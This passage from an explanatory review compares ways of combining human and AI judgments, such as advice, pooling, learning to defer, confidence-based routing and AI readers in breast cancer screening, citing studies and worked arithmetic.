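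Kong and colleagues estimated these quantities from ChatBench, an experiment where online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, stated a confidence level, saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and answered again. In the 2,199 cases they analysed, workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. They estimated β at 0.285, which means workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight they should have. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, though it was about 20% in mathematics.

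Double-counting could hardly have hurt anyone at such low overlap. The data rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but are little help in estimating how much of it they noticed. ChatBench is therefore evidence of too little trust, while harmful correlation neglect remains a prediction of the model.

The trust estimate may also be too low. To measure the strength of the AI's evidence, Kong and colleagues asked each model the same question up to 50 times and counted how often it was right. Workers couldn't see that figure, so some of their apparent distrust may have come from not knowing which questions the AI was good at.

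### Advice and pooling with the same people and AI

ChatBench also allows a direct comparison, because every worker gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Whenever that first answer differed from the AI's, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with the answer more likely to be right, according to a formula that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on the question.

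| AI model | Worker decides after seeing the AI's answer | Formula decides | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 78.1% | 78.7% |

With GPT-4o, the formula beat the advised workers, mainly because it sided with the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. With Llama, the workers beat the formula. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning. The comparison also favours the formula because it uses the AI's success rate on each question, which nobody can know for a new question before finding out the answer. Even with this help, the formula did not beat either AI alone.

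Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten datasets in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice, about 41,800 judgments in all. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, and spotting deepfakes and fake reviews. They compared the advised decisions with the hybrid confirmation tree, which adds a second person's judgment only when the first person disagrees with the AI. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and its pooled advantage was 4.45 points.

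The two arrangements differ only when the person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. On average, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the person was right in 13%. People who saw the AI's answer switched to it in only 34% of the cases where they should have, and correctly kept their own in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The second person in the tree, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

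These percentages also make it possible to compare both arrangements with two simpler rules.

| Who settles the 34 disagreements | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the first person is right (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |
| A coin | 10.5 | 6.5 | 17.0 |

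When people who saw the advice disagreed with the AI, their final answers were barely more accurate than a coin flip. They mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person settled disagreements more accurately, but on these averages did no better than always siding with the AI, which doesn't require a second person. Always siding with the AI only makes sense if the firm knows that the AI is more accurate, whereas the tree doesn't require anyone to know which is better. In one dataset of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%.

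The tree also uses more human judgment than advice does, because it brings in a second person as a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Some of its advantage over advice comes from that person's knowledge and would disappear if the firm could afford only one person. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third of participants, advice did better than the tree.

*Beyond AI advice* uses a formula to show how good people would have to be at taking advice. Let *h* be the share of correct opposing advice that a person accepts and *f* the share of wrong opposing advice. If the person and the AI are right with probabilities p_H and p_M and err independently, the accuracy of the advised person is

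p_H·p_M + p_H(1 − p_M)(1 − f) + (1 − p_H)p_M·h

The tree's accuracy is the same expression with h = p_H and f = 1 − p_H. So to match the tree without leaning towards or against the AI, people must judge advice as accurately as a colleague would judge the case from scratch. On average across the ten datasets, people accepted a third of the correct advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. Based on these averages, they would have matched the tree if they had accepted about half of the correct advice and still rejected 80% of the wrong advice.

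Even when the AI's answers were explained, people given its advice were usually less accurate than the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the two in 16 further conditions with explanations and found the tree more accurate in 11, about the same in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task of detecting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time. A second person was therefore little use as a tiebreaker. The AI was right 87% of the time, so people could have matched or beaten the tree by following the AI more often.

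### What people can do in a conversation with AI

The formulas in these comparisons could only choose between existing answers. A person working with an AI model can ask why it gave an answer, point out something it left out and get a new answer. A physician might mention that a patient takes blood thinners, which the model hadn't been given as information, and the exchange might lead to a treatment that neither would have suggested alone. There is also no obvious way to average two essays or two computer programs. Steyvers and Kumar recommend AI systems that people can question in ordinary language, and cite pathologists who found an image-search tool more useful and trustworthy when they could adjust the search.

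Advice has sometimes worked very well even without conversation. In the experiment with bird photographs, people who saw the AI's predictions did better than people alone or the AI alone. The 2024 review's positive average for creating content also fits the case for working together, but it is not distinguishable from zero.

A randomised trial of a task involving real collaboration gave mixed results. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. The teams had to reproduce some of its results from the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the rest had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not read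 the paper, code or data themselves.

| Outcome | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

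AI assistance made little difference to most outcomes, but the assisted teams found less than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. In later focus groups, members of assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as locating files and writing routine code, but kept control of the ideas. They also felt that it had sped up their work, although the measured times show no gain. The focus groups don't explain why the assisted teams found fewer major errors. People may have searched less carefully when they had an assistant, but the trial did not test this.

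Lists of errors are one kind of open-ended work that is easy to pool. If a journal had a team without AI and an AI-led team check the same paper separately, their merged list would contain between 1.70 and 1.93 major errors on average, depending on how much the two lists overlapped. That is at least twice as many as the assisted teams found, though it would take two teams, and someone would have to weed out false alarms. The team without AI would find most of those errors. But the trial ran in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models would probably find many more errors by themselves, which could change both the merged list and what an assisted team can do.

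## Assigning each case to the person or the AI model

Pooling and AI advice both take up a person's time on every case. Under specialisation, each piece of work goes to the person or the AI model, whichever does it better, so people can spend their time where it makes the most difference.

### Splitting a task into parts

Suppose a firm has 1,000 applicants for ten jobs. A model can read all the résumés in minutes, and managers can then interview the 50 most promising applicants. Pooling the managers' impressions with the model's prediction for every applicant would require 1,000 interviews. If the firm splits the task instead, managers collect private information only about people it might plausibly hire.

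The drawback is that nobody corrects the model's mistakes in the first stage. If the model shortlists 80% of the applicants who would do well, and managers recognise 80% of the good applicants they interview, the firm identifies only 64% of the good applicants. The same loss occurs in medical screening when both the person and the model must flag a patient. A longer shortlist reduces the loss but requires more interviews.

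Some tasks don't divide easily into parts, but a person and a model can still divide the cases. For example, if a radiologist and a model can both read X-rays, a hospital can send some X-rays to the radiologist and the rest to the model.

### Two parties with the same average

Suppose a firm's cases are of two kinds, A and B, which are equally common.

| | Accuracy on kind A | Accuracy on kind B | Overall |
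|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Person | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Routing by kind | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The person and the AI are equally accurate overall, but sending kind A to the AI and kind B to the person is 10 percentage points more accurate than using either alone. It is also more accurate than combining only their votes and settling disagreements by coin toss, which would score 75%. Specialisation can therefore help even when overall accuracy is equal. Choudhary and colleagues argue for pooling when neither party is clearly better, but a firm needs to compare the two on each kind of case before relying on that argument.

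If a_M(x) and a_H(x) are the model's and the person's accuracy on cases with features x, the best possible routing has an accuracy of

average over all cases of max(a_M(x), a_H(x))

Giving each kind of case to whichever party is more accurate on it never yields lower accuracy than giving every case to the better party overall. It yields higher accuracy only if the AI is better on some kinds and the person on others. If the AI scored 90% on kind A and 82% on kind B, and beat the person on both, the firm should give it every case.

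### Learning to defer

Cases rarely come with labels showing whether the person or the AI model will handle them better. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that learn this from past cases. It extends an older idea, the reject option, which *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer, for a smaller penalty than it would get for a mistake. The reject option accounts for the model's uncertainty, but not for how well the person who takes over will do.

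Madras and colleagues formulated learning to defer to human experts in 2018, according to *DeferredSeg* (2026). In 2019, Raghu and colleagues worked on algorithmic triage, a closely related problem. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provided a training method that many later papers build on.

Training requires three things for each past case: its features x, the correct answer y and the person's answer m. The system has two parts. A classifier, h, answers cases, and a rejector, r, decides who answers. If r(x) = 0, the classifier's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1, the case goes to the person. The loss on each case is

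L = 1[r(x) = 0] × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + 1[r(x) = 1] × 1[m ≠ y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore 1 if the chosen party is wrong and 0 if it is right. A firm can add the cost of the person's time to the second term. Without that cost, the average loss is lowest if the system defers whenever

P(person is right | x) > P(classifier's best answer is right | x)

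The rejector uses only x. It can't use the person's answer to the new case, because it must first decide whether to ask for one.

This loss jumps between 0 and 1, so the usual training methods, which follow a smooth slope downhill, can't minimise it directly. As *Who Should Predict?* (2023) explains, researchers instead use a smooth "surrogate" loss, chosen so that minimising it also minimises the real one. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability p to each ordinary answer and to "defer", and the loss on each case is

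−log p(y) − 1[m = y] × log p(defer)

The first term favours a high probability for the correct answer, and the second favours a high probability for "defer" on cases that the person gets right. Let e be the person's chance of being right on cases with features x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each answer becomes its true probability divided by 1 + e, and the output for "defer" becomes e/(1 + e). Suppose the most likely diagnosis for a type of X-ray has a probability of 70%, and a radiologist is right about such X-rays 80% of the time. The output for that diagnosis is 0.7/1.8, or about 0.39, and the output for "defer" is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so the system defers to the radiologist.

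Mozannar and Sontag also use a weight, α, that can make the classifier's errors count for less on cases the person gets right, so that training can focus on the other cases. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the guarantee of reaching the best rule holds only if α is 1. Their method trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each answer and another for "defer".

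*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) notes that the person may outperform even the best possible classifier because the person is likely to have extra information. But the rejector can account for that information only on average. Suppose a doctor has examined only some patients in person, and the records don't show which. The rejector applies the same success rate to both groups, while a pool could use the doctor's confidence about each patient.

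### Routing by the AI's confidence

A simpler router uses only the model's confidence. The AI decides the cases on which its confidence is high, and a person decides the rest. (Triage in breast screening applies a similar idea.)

Suppose an AI model has high confidence in half of all cases, and is right in 90% of those and 60% of the rest. A person also has high confidence in half of all cases, and is right in 95% of those and 55% of the rest. Each is right 75% of the time overall. Their errors are independent, and so are their confidence levels. The table compares routing with an ensemble that follows whichever member has been right more often at its stated level of confidence.

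| AI's confidence | Person's confidence | Share of cases | Routing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 25% | AI: 90% | Person: 95% |
| High | Low | 25% | AI: 90% | AI: 90% |
| Low | High | 25% | Person: 95% | Person: 95% |
| Low | Low | 25% | Person: 55% | AI: 60% |
| **All cases** | | 100% | **82.5%** | **85%** |

The ensemble is 2.5 points more accurate, but the person has to judge every case instead of half of them. The firm could get half of this gain without any extra human work by asking the person only when the AI's confidence is low, and using the AI's answer if the person is unsure too. Accuracy would then be 83.75%. The other half of the gain comes from cases where a confident person overrules a confident AI, which is possible only if the person judges those cases as well.

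If the person's accuracies are 90% and 60%, like the AI's, both methods score 82.5%, but pooling takes twice as much human work. The person is then never more reliable than a confident AI or less reliable than an unsure one, so the second opinion never justifies changing the decision that routing would give.

### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and an AI model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied whether an AI should advise radiologists or take some of their cases. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Across four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no other information about patients. The researchers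 treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct diagnosis.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

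In the statistical model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 would be full weight. They also did the double-counting that Kong and colleagues studied, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to handle each case, given the AI's prediction. The options were to use the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best option is the one that minimises

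m × (expected loss from wrong decisions) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

where m is the cost in dollars of missing a diagnosis. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and estimated from the participants' decisions that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

The study focused on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If missing it costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every patient to an unaided radiologist, the most accurate policy reduced the loss from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

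These results are strong evidence against showing every prediction to every radiologist, but weaker evidence about pooling. A formula that combined a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so having both read the X-ray could improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues left such a system out of their main comparison because radiologists might exaggerate their estimates if they knew that a formula would adjust them. They also calculated the routing policy from the experiment's data instead of testing it on new patients.

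In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained learning-to-defer systems on a public dataset of 324 chest X-rays that appears to come from the same experiment. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9% and radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. A standard system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, a radiologist with AI assistance, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38% of cases.

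That second result is surprisingly good. One version scored 97.5% when its only input was which of 14 conditions the question was about. It could only choose one option per condition, so the three options would have to differ greatly from condition to condition, even though their averages were within half a point of one another. The result is also hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that few cases should go to radiologists with AI assistance. The researchers had merged the radiologists into a single "expert" because different radiologists had read different X-rays. A hospital with changing staff would face the same problem, because a router that has learned the strengths of an average radiologist may be wrong about the one on duty.

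Standard learning to defer did better on two larger datasets. On one, it scored 95.0%, compared with 91.0% for the AI and 90.2% for radiologists. But the researchers simulated the AI's answers on that dataset and gave them a different error rate for each condition, which built in the differences that routing relies on.

### Testing a routing policy on new cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) used one experiment to design a routing policy and another to test it. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers converted its output into a calibrated probability, x, that a statement was true.

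In the first experiment, 1,501 people saw x for every statement. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly at each value of x. An AI that decides alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so a statement should go to a person only if

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

When x was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When x was near 0 or 1, people would have done better by copying the AI. The best policy was therefore to give people the statements with x between 0.33 and 0.69 and leave the rest to the AI.

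Unlike earlier work on triage, the method allows for the possibility that people judge differently once they receive only the doubtful cases. In one version of the policy, people didn't see x for each statement, but the researchers told them that 57% of the statements they would receive were true. In the full database, 65% were true.

In the second experiment, 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five policies. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those that the AI decided alone.

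| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| Routing, people don't see the AI's probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Routing, people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Formula combines the person's and the AI's probabilities | 75.3% | About 45 seconds |

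Routing was more accurate than the AI alone and took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received made no significant difference. The formula in the last row, a form of statistical pooling, was only 0.4 points more accurate than routing. However, it used answers from people who had already seen the AI's probability, so it doesn't show how accurate an ensemble of independent judgments would have been.

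The worked example with confidence levels suggests why the formula gained so little. Having people judge every case is worthwhile if they can tell when to overrule a confident AI, but these participants were badly overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the gain over using the AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People would be barely more accurate than Sol on most of the statements they received. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

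These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. They may also overstate how much people could add, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### Human and AI raters at Google DeepMind

To train and evaluate their models, AI developers need accurate ratings of the models' answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two options: pooling human and AI ratings, or sending each example to a human or an AI rater.

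In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a system that routes examples by the AI's confidence. The task was to judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

1. An AI rater researches a sentence on the web and gives a verdict, and it does this 50 times. Its answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.
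2. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's answer is final.
3. Otherwise, several people rate the sentence, and their most common verdict is final.

The system pools the AI's runs with one another, and does the same with the people's ratings. It uses routing to decide whether the AI or the people give the verdict on each sentence. It never combines their verdicts, so it isn't a human–AI ensemble, although the researchers call it "hybridization".

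Pooling the people's ratings raised their accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Assigning those sentences, about 15% of the total, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which slightly inflates the result, but accuracy was also higher than the AI's alone at a range of other thresholds.

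Jain and colleagues then tried different ways of helping people with the sentences they received. Showing them the web pages and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, helped most. It raised accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged.

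Some of the improvement to 91.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, individual unaided raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, routing scored 90.3% without assistance, and showing people the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

### Where routing fails

Routing depends on recognising which cases suit which party. In the example with kinds A and B, sending every case to the wrong party would give an accuracy of 65%. A router that identifies each kind correctly a share q of the time scores

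65% + q × 20 percentage points

If q is 75%, the score is 80%. If q is 50%, the score is 75%, the same as for either party alone. If one party is stronger overall, q has to be higher than 50% for routing to match that party alone. For example, if the AI scores 95% on kind A and 65% on kind B, or 80% overall, routing beats the AI alone only if q is above 62.5%. A new kind of case is especially risky because the router has no record of how either party handles it and may mistake it for a familiar one.

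An overconfident model lowers the accuracy of routing more than that of pooling. In the example where the person's accuracies were 95% and 55%, the AI was right in 90% of its high-confidence cases. If it is right in only 70% of them, routing's accuracy falls from 82.5% to 72.5%, which is worse than the person alone. The ensemble's accuracy falls half as much, from 85% to 80%, because a confident person still overrules the AI in half of the affected cases.

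Routing also makes such errors harder to notice, since no person looks at the cases that the AI decides. Choudhary and colleagues point out that an ensemble is easier to reverse because it always shows how each party would have done alone. A firm that uses routing can recover some of this information by having people judge a random sample of the AI's cases. If the firm also learns the correct answers to 200 of them, it can estimate the AI's accuracy with a standard error of two or three percentage points, which is easily small enough to detect a fall from 90% to 70%.

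A change in the mix of cases does little harm if the router still recognises each kind. If kind B grew from 50% to 80% of cases in the original example, routing would score 82%, compared with 78% for the person and 66% for the AI. A change in how accurate the person or the AI is on a given kind is more dangerous. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose images the AI often misreads with high confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that a firm can recalibrate the AI as its data change, but only if the change is slow enough for new outcomes to reveal it.

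People's accuracy changes too. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis doesn't cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. Google DeepMind's raters became much more accurate between rounds, so a router trained on their early ratings would later have sent them too few sentences. Limited availability matters most when a run of unfamiliar cases lowers the AI's confidence and sends people more work than they can handle. A fixed confidence threshold then works poorly, and the firm should instead give people the cases where they are expected to outperform the AI the most.

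## Adding an AI model to a group or replacing one of its members

A firm where two people judge each case can add an AI model or replace one of them with it. According to the second proposition of Choudhary and colleagues, keeping both people makes more sense the more their errors differ. If they mostly make the same mistakes, the firm pays a second salary for little extra accuracy.

### The arithmetic of a third member

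Suppose two managers and a model forecast sales. Each has a typical error of 10, and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each manager's. The average of one manager's forecast and the model's has an error variance of (100 + 100 + 40)/4 = 60. If r is the correlation between the two managers' errors, the average of all three forecasts has a variance of

(300 + 2 × (20 + 20 + 100r)) / 9 = (380 + 200r) / 9

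The table gives the error variance of each team.

| Correlation between the managers' errors | Both managers, no model | One manager and the model | Both managers and the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 60 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 60 | 53.3 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

When the two managers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, replacing one manager with the model leaves the typical error at 7.7, while adding the model to both managers lowers it to 6.8. At a correlation of 0.8, replacing a manager lowers the typical error from 9.5 to 7.7, and keeping the second manager as well does not improve a plain average. Above 0.8, keeping the second manager makes the plain average worse, because two people who make nearly the same errors have two-thirds of the weight. Better weights help a little. At 0.8, the best mix gives the model 47% and each manager about 27%, which lowers the variance to 57.3 and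 the typical error to about 7.6.

More generally, if the model's errors have a correlation of c with each manager's, keeping both managers improves the plain average only when the correlation between the managers' own errors, r, is below 0.75 + c/4. The managers' similarity to each other therefore matters more than their similarity to the model. This supports a corollary that Choudhary and colleagues call surprising, that people risk replacement because they resemble their colleagues, not because they resemble the AI.

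But that applies only if both managers' errors are equally correlated with the model's. A firm that has decided to keep just one manager should check how strongly each one's errors correlate with the model's, because the less accurate manager may be the one to keep. Suppose manager A has a typical error of 10 and an error correlation of 0.7 with the model, while manager B has a typical error of 12 and an error correlation of 0.1. Averaging A with the model gives a typical error of 9.2, and averaging B with the model gives 8.2.

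Choudhary and colleagues also expect a mixed team to stay diverse more easily than an all-human one, since junior staff tend to conform to their managers. They suggest that it may help if people can't follow the model's reasoning, because they are then less likely to adopt it. This is doubtful if people can see the model's answers, because Fügener and colleagues found that people's judgments converged when they received the same AI advice.

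### How double reading works

Breast screening is a good test of the proposition because many European programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Sweden, the two radiologists work without knowing each other's verdict. If both consider the mammogram normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In Germany, a head radiologist joins the discussion.

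Practice varies more in the UK. Some services send only disagreements to arbitration, a second stage, while others send every proposed recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Seeing it probably makes the two readers' errors more alike.

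Double reading is therefore only partly an ensemble. The first stage uses an "either" rule to choose which cases to discuss, and people then decide those cases together. An AI system that joins as a reader can send a case to discussion, but it can't recall anyone by itself.

### Four reading teams in Stockholm

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested both adding AI to a pair of radiologists and replacing one of the pair with it. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and a commercial AI system independently read mammograms from the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to discussion. The researchers recorded who had flagged each case, so they could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

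| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Cases discussed | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| First-stage readings by radiologists | 111,162 | 55,581 | 0 | 111,162 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI increased cancer detection by 4%, reduced recalls by 4% and halved the radiologists' first-stage reading. Adding the AI to the two radiologists increased cancer detection by 8%, but also increased recalls by 5% and discussions by 46%. The AI alone found about as many cancers as the two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls, though radiologists still discussed every case it flagged.

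Subtracting one team's results from another's shows what a reader found that the other two did not.

| | Flagged only by the AI | Flagged only by the second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cases discussed | 1,898 | 1,030 |
| Women recalled | 87 | 160 |
| Cancers found | 19 | 8 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 5% |

The flags that only the AI raised were more useful than those that only the second radiologist raised. After the first radiologist and the AI had read all the mammograms, the second radiologist found one more cancer for about every 7,000. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, puts the time to read a mammogram at 30 to 60 seconds, so finding each of those cancers took roughly 60 to 115 hours. Some programmes might consider that worthwhile, but it is a lot of time where radiologists are scarce.

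The people in the discussion knew which reader had flagged each case. They recalled fewer than 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 40% of those whom at least one radiologist had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two radiologists had seen nothing made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the AI could help find. The fall in recalls is also less certain, because if the AI had replaced a radiologist, only one radiologist would have cleared those cases, and the people in the discussion might have recalled more women.

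The 4% gain in cancers also depends on the AI's threshold, which the researchers had set so that, on older mammograms, one radiologist plus the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. A lower threshold would probably have increased both the number of cancers found and the number of cases to discuss.

### A German test of the third reader

A smaller German study found a similar pattern with a different AI system. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and the AI system Transpara read mammograms from 15,356 women. Together they found 115 cancers.

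| Readers | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 or 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Keeping the second radiologist alongside the AI led to the detection of four or five more cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 134 more recalls. Recalls rose slightly when the AI replaced a radiologist, whereas they fell in Stockholm.

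The study also shows roughly how much the readers' errors overlapped. The average radiologist missed 27 of the 115 cancers and the AI missed 13. If misses were unrelated, two radiologists would both have missed about six cancers, and a radiologist and the AI about three. The actual figures were ten for the two radiologists and four or five for the radiologist and the AI. The radiologists seem to have shared more misses than chance would produce, which, by Choudhary and colleagues' reasoning, favours replacement. The numbers are small, though, and leave out any cancers that all three readers missed.

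Counting cancers treats them all as equally important. Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, and all nine were luminal A-like, a type that tends to grow slowly. The 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. The AI caught 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, compared with seven for the average radiologist. It caught eight of 12 triple-negative cancers, while the average radiologist caught ten. If that pattern held in larger studies, the best partner for this AI would be a radiologist who is good at spotting triple-negative cancers, even if a colleague had a better overall record. Lehnen and colleagues did not test particular pairings, and ScreenTrustCAD always kept the radiologist who had read first.

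### When the discussion cancels the gain

An AI system can add new information at the first stage without changing the final decisions. Kelly and colleagues applied a Google system to old mammograms from 115,973 women and counted every cancer diagnosed over the following 39 months. When the AI replaced the second reader at the first stage, the human-AI pair detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had detected.

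In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then tested the second stage with the same system. They studied 45,602 women from two NHS services and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
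| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

(Sensitivity is low because the study counts cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which were probably invisible to people at the time.)

The AI's advantage in sensitivity shrank from almost 10 percentage points to about one. Arbitration removed most of the false alarms, but the readers also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They sometimes had reason to distrust what it showed them. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of these women, and the AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of them. For another 24, however, it had marked only the cancer.

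Replacing a reader with an AI model also moves work from first readings to arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 22% at the service that already reviewed every proposed recall, and by 142% at the one that reviewed only disagreements. They estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, but their counts imply a fall of about 34% if an arbitration takes five times as long as a first reading, as they assume. Kelly and colleagues calculated a fall of 32% on the same assumption.

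### Calling the second reader only when needed

A programme can also keep the second person for some cases and not others. The GEMINI study (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) compared 17 ways of using an AI system on the same 10,889 women in Aberdeen. It combined live use of the AI with simulation.

In one simulated arrangement, a second person read each case unless the first reader and the AI both judged it normal. This would have reduced human readings by 37% and recalls by 12%, while still finding all 106 cancers that ordinary double reading found. Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree is similar, but it calls in a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, not when both flag a case.

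The live part of the study used the AI as an extra reader. When the AI flagged a woman whom double reading had not recalled, people reviewed her mammogram again. They did 1,345 of these reviews, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Arbitration had already cleared four of the 11 women.

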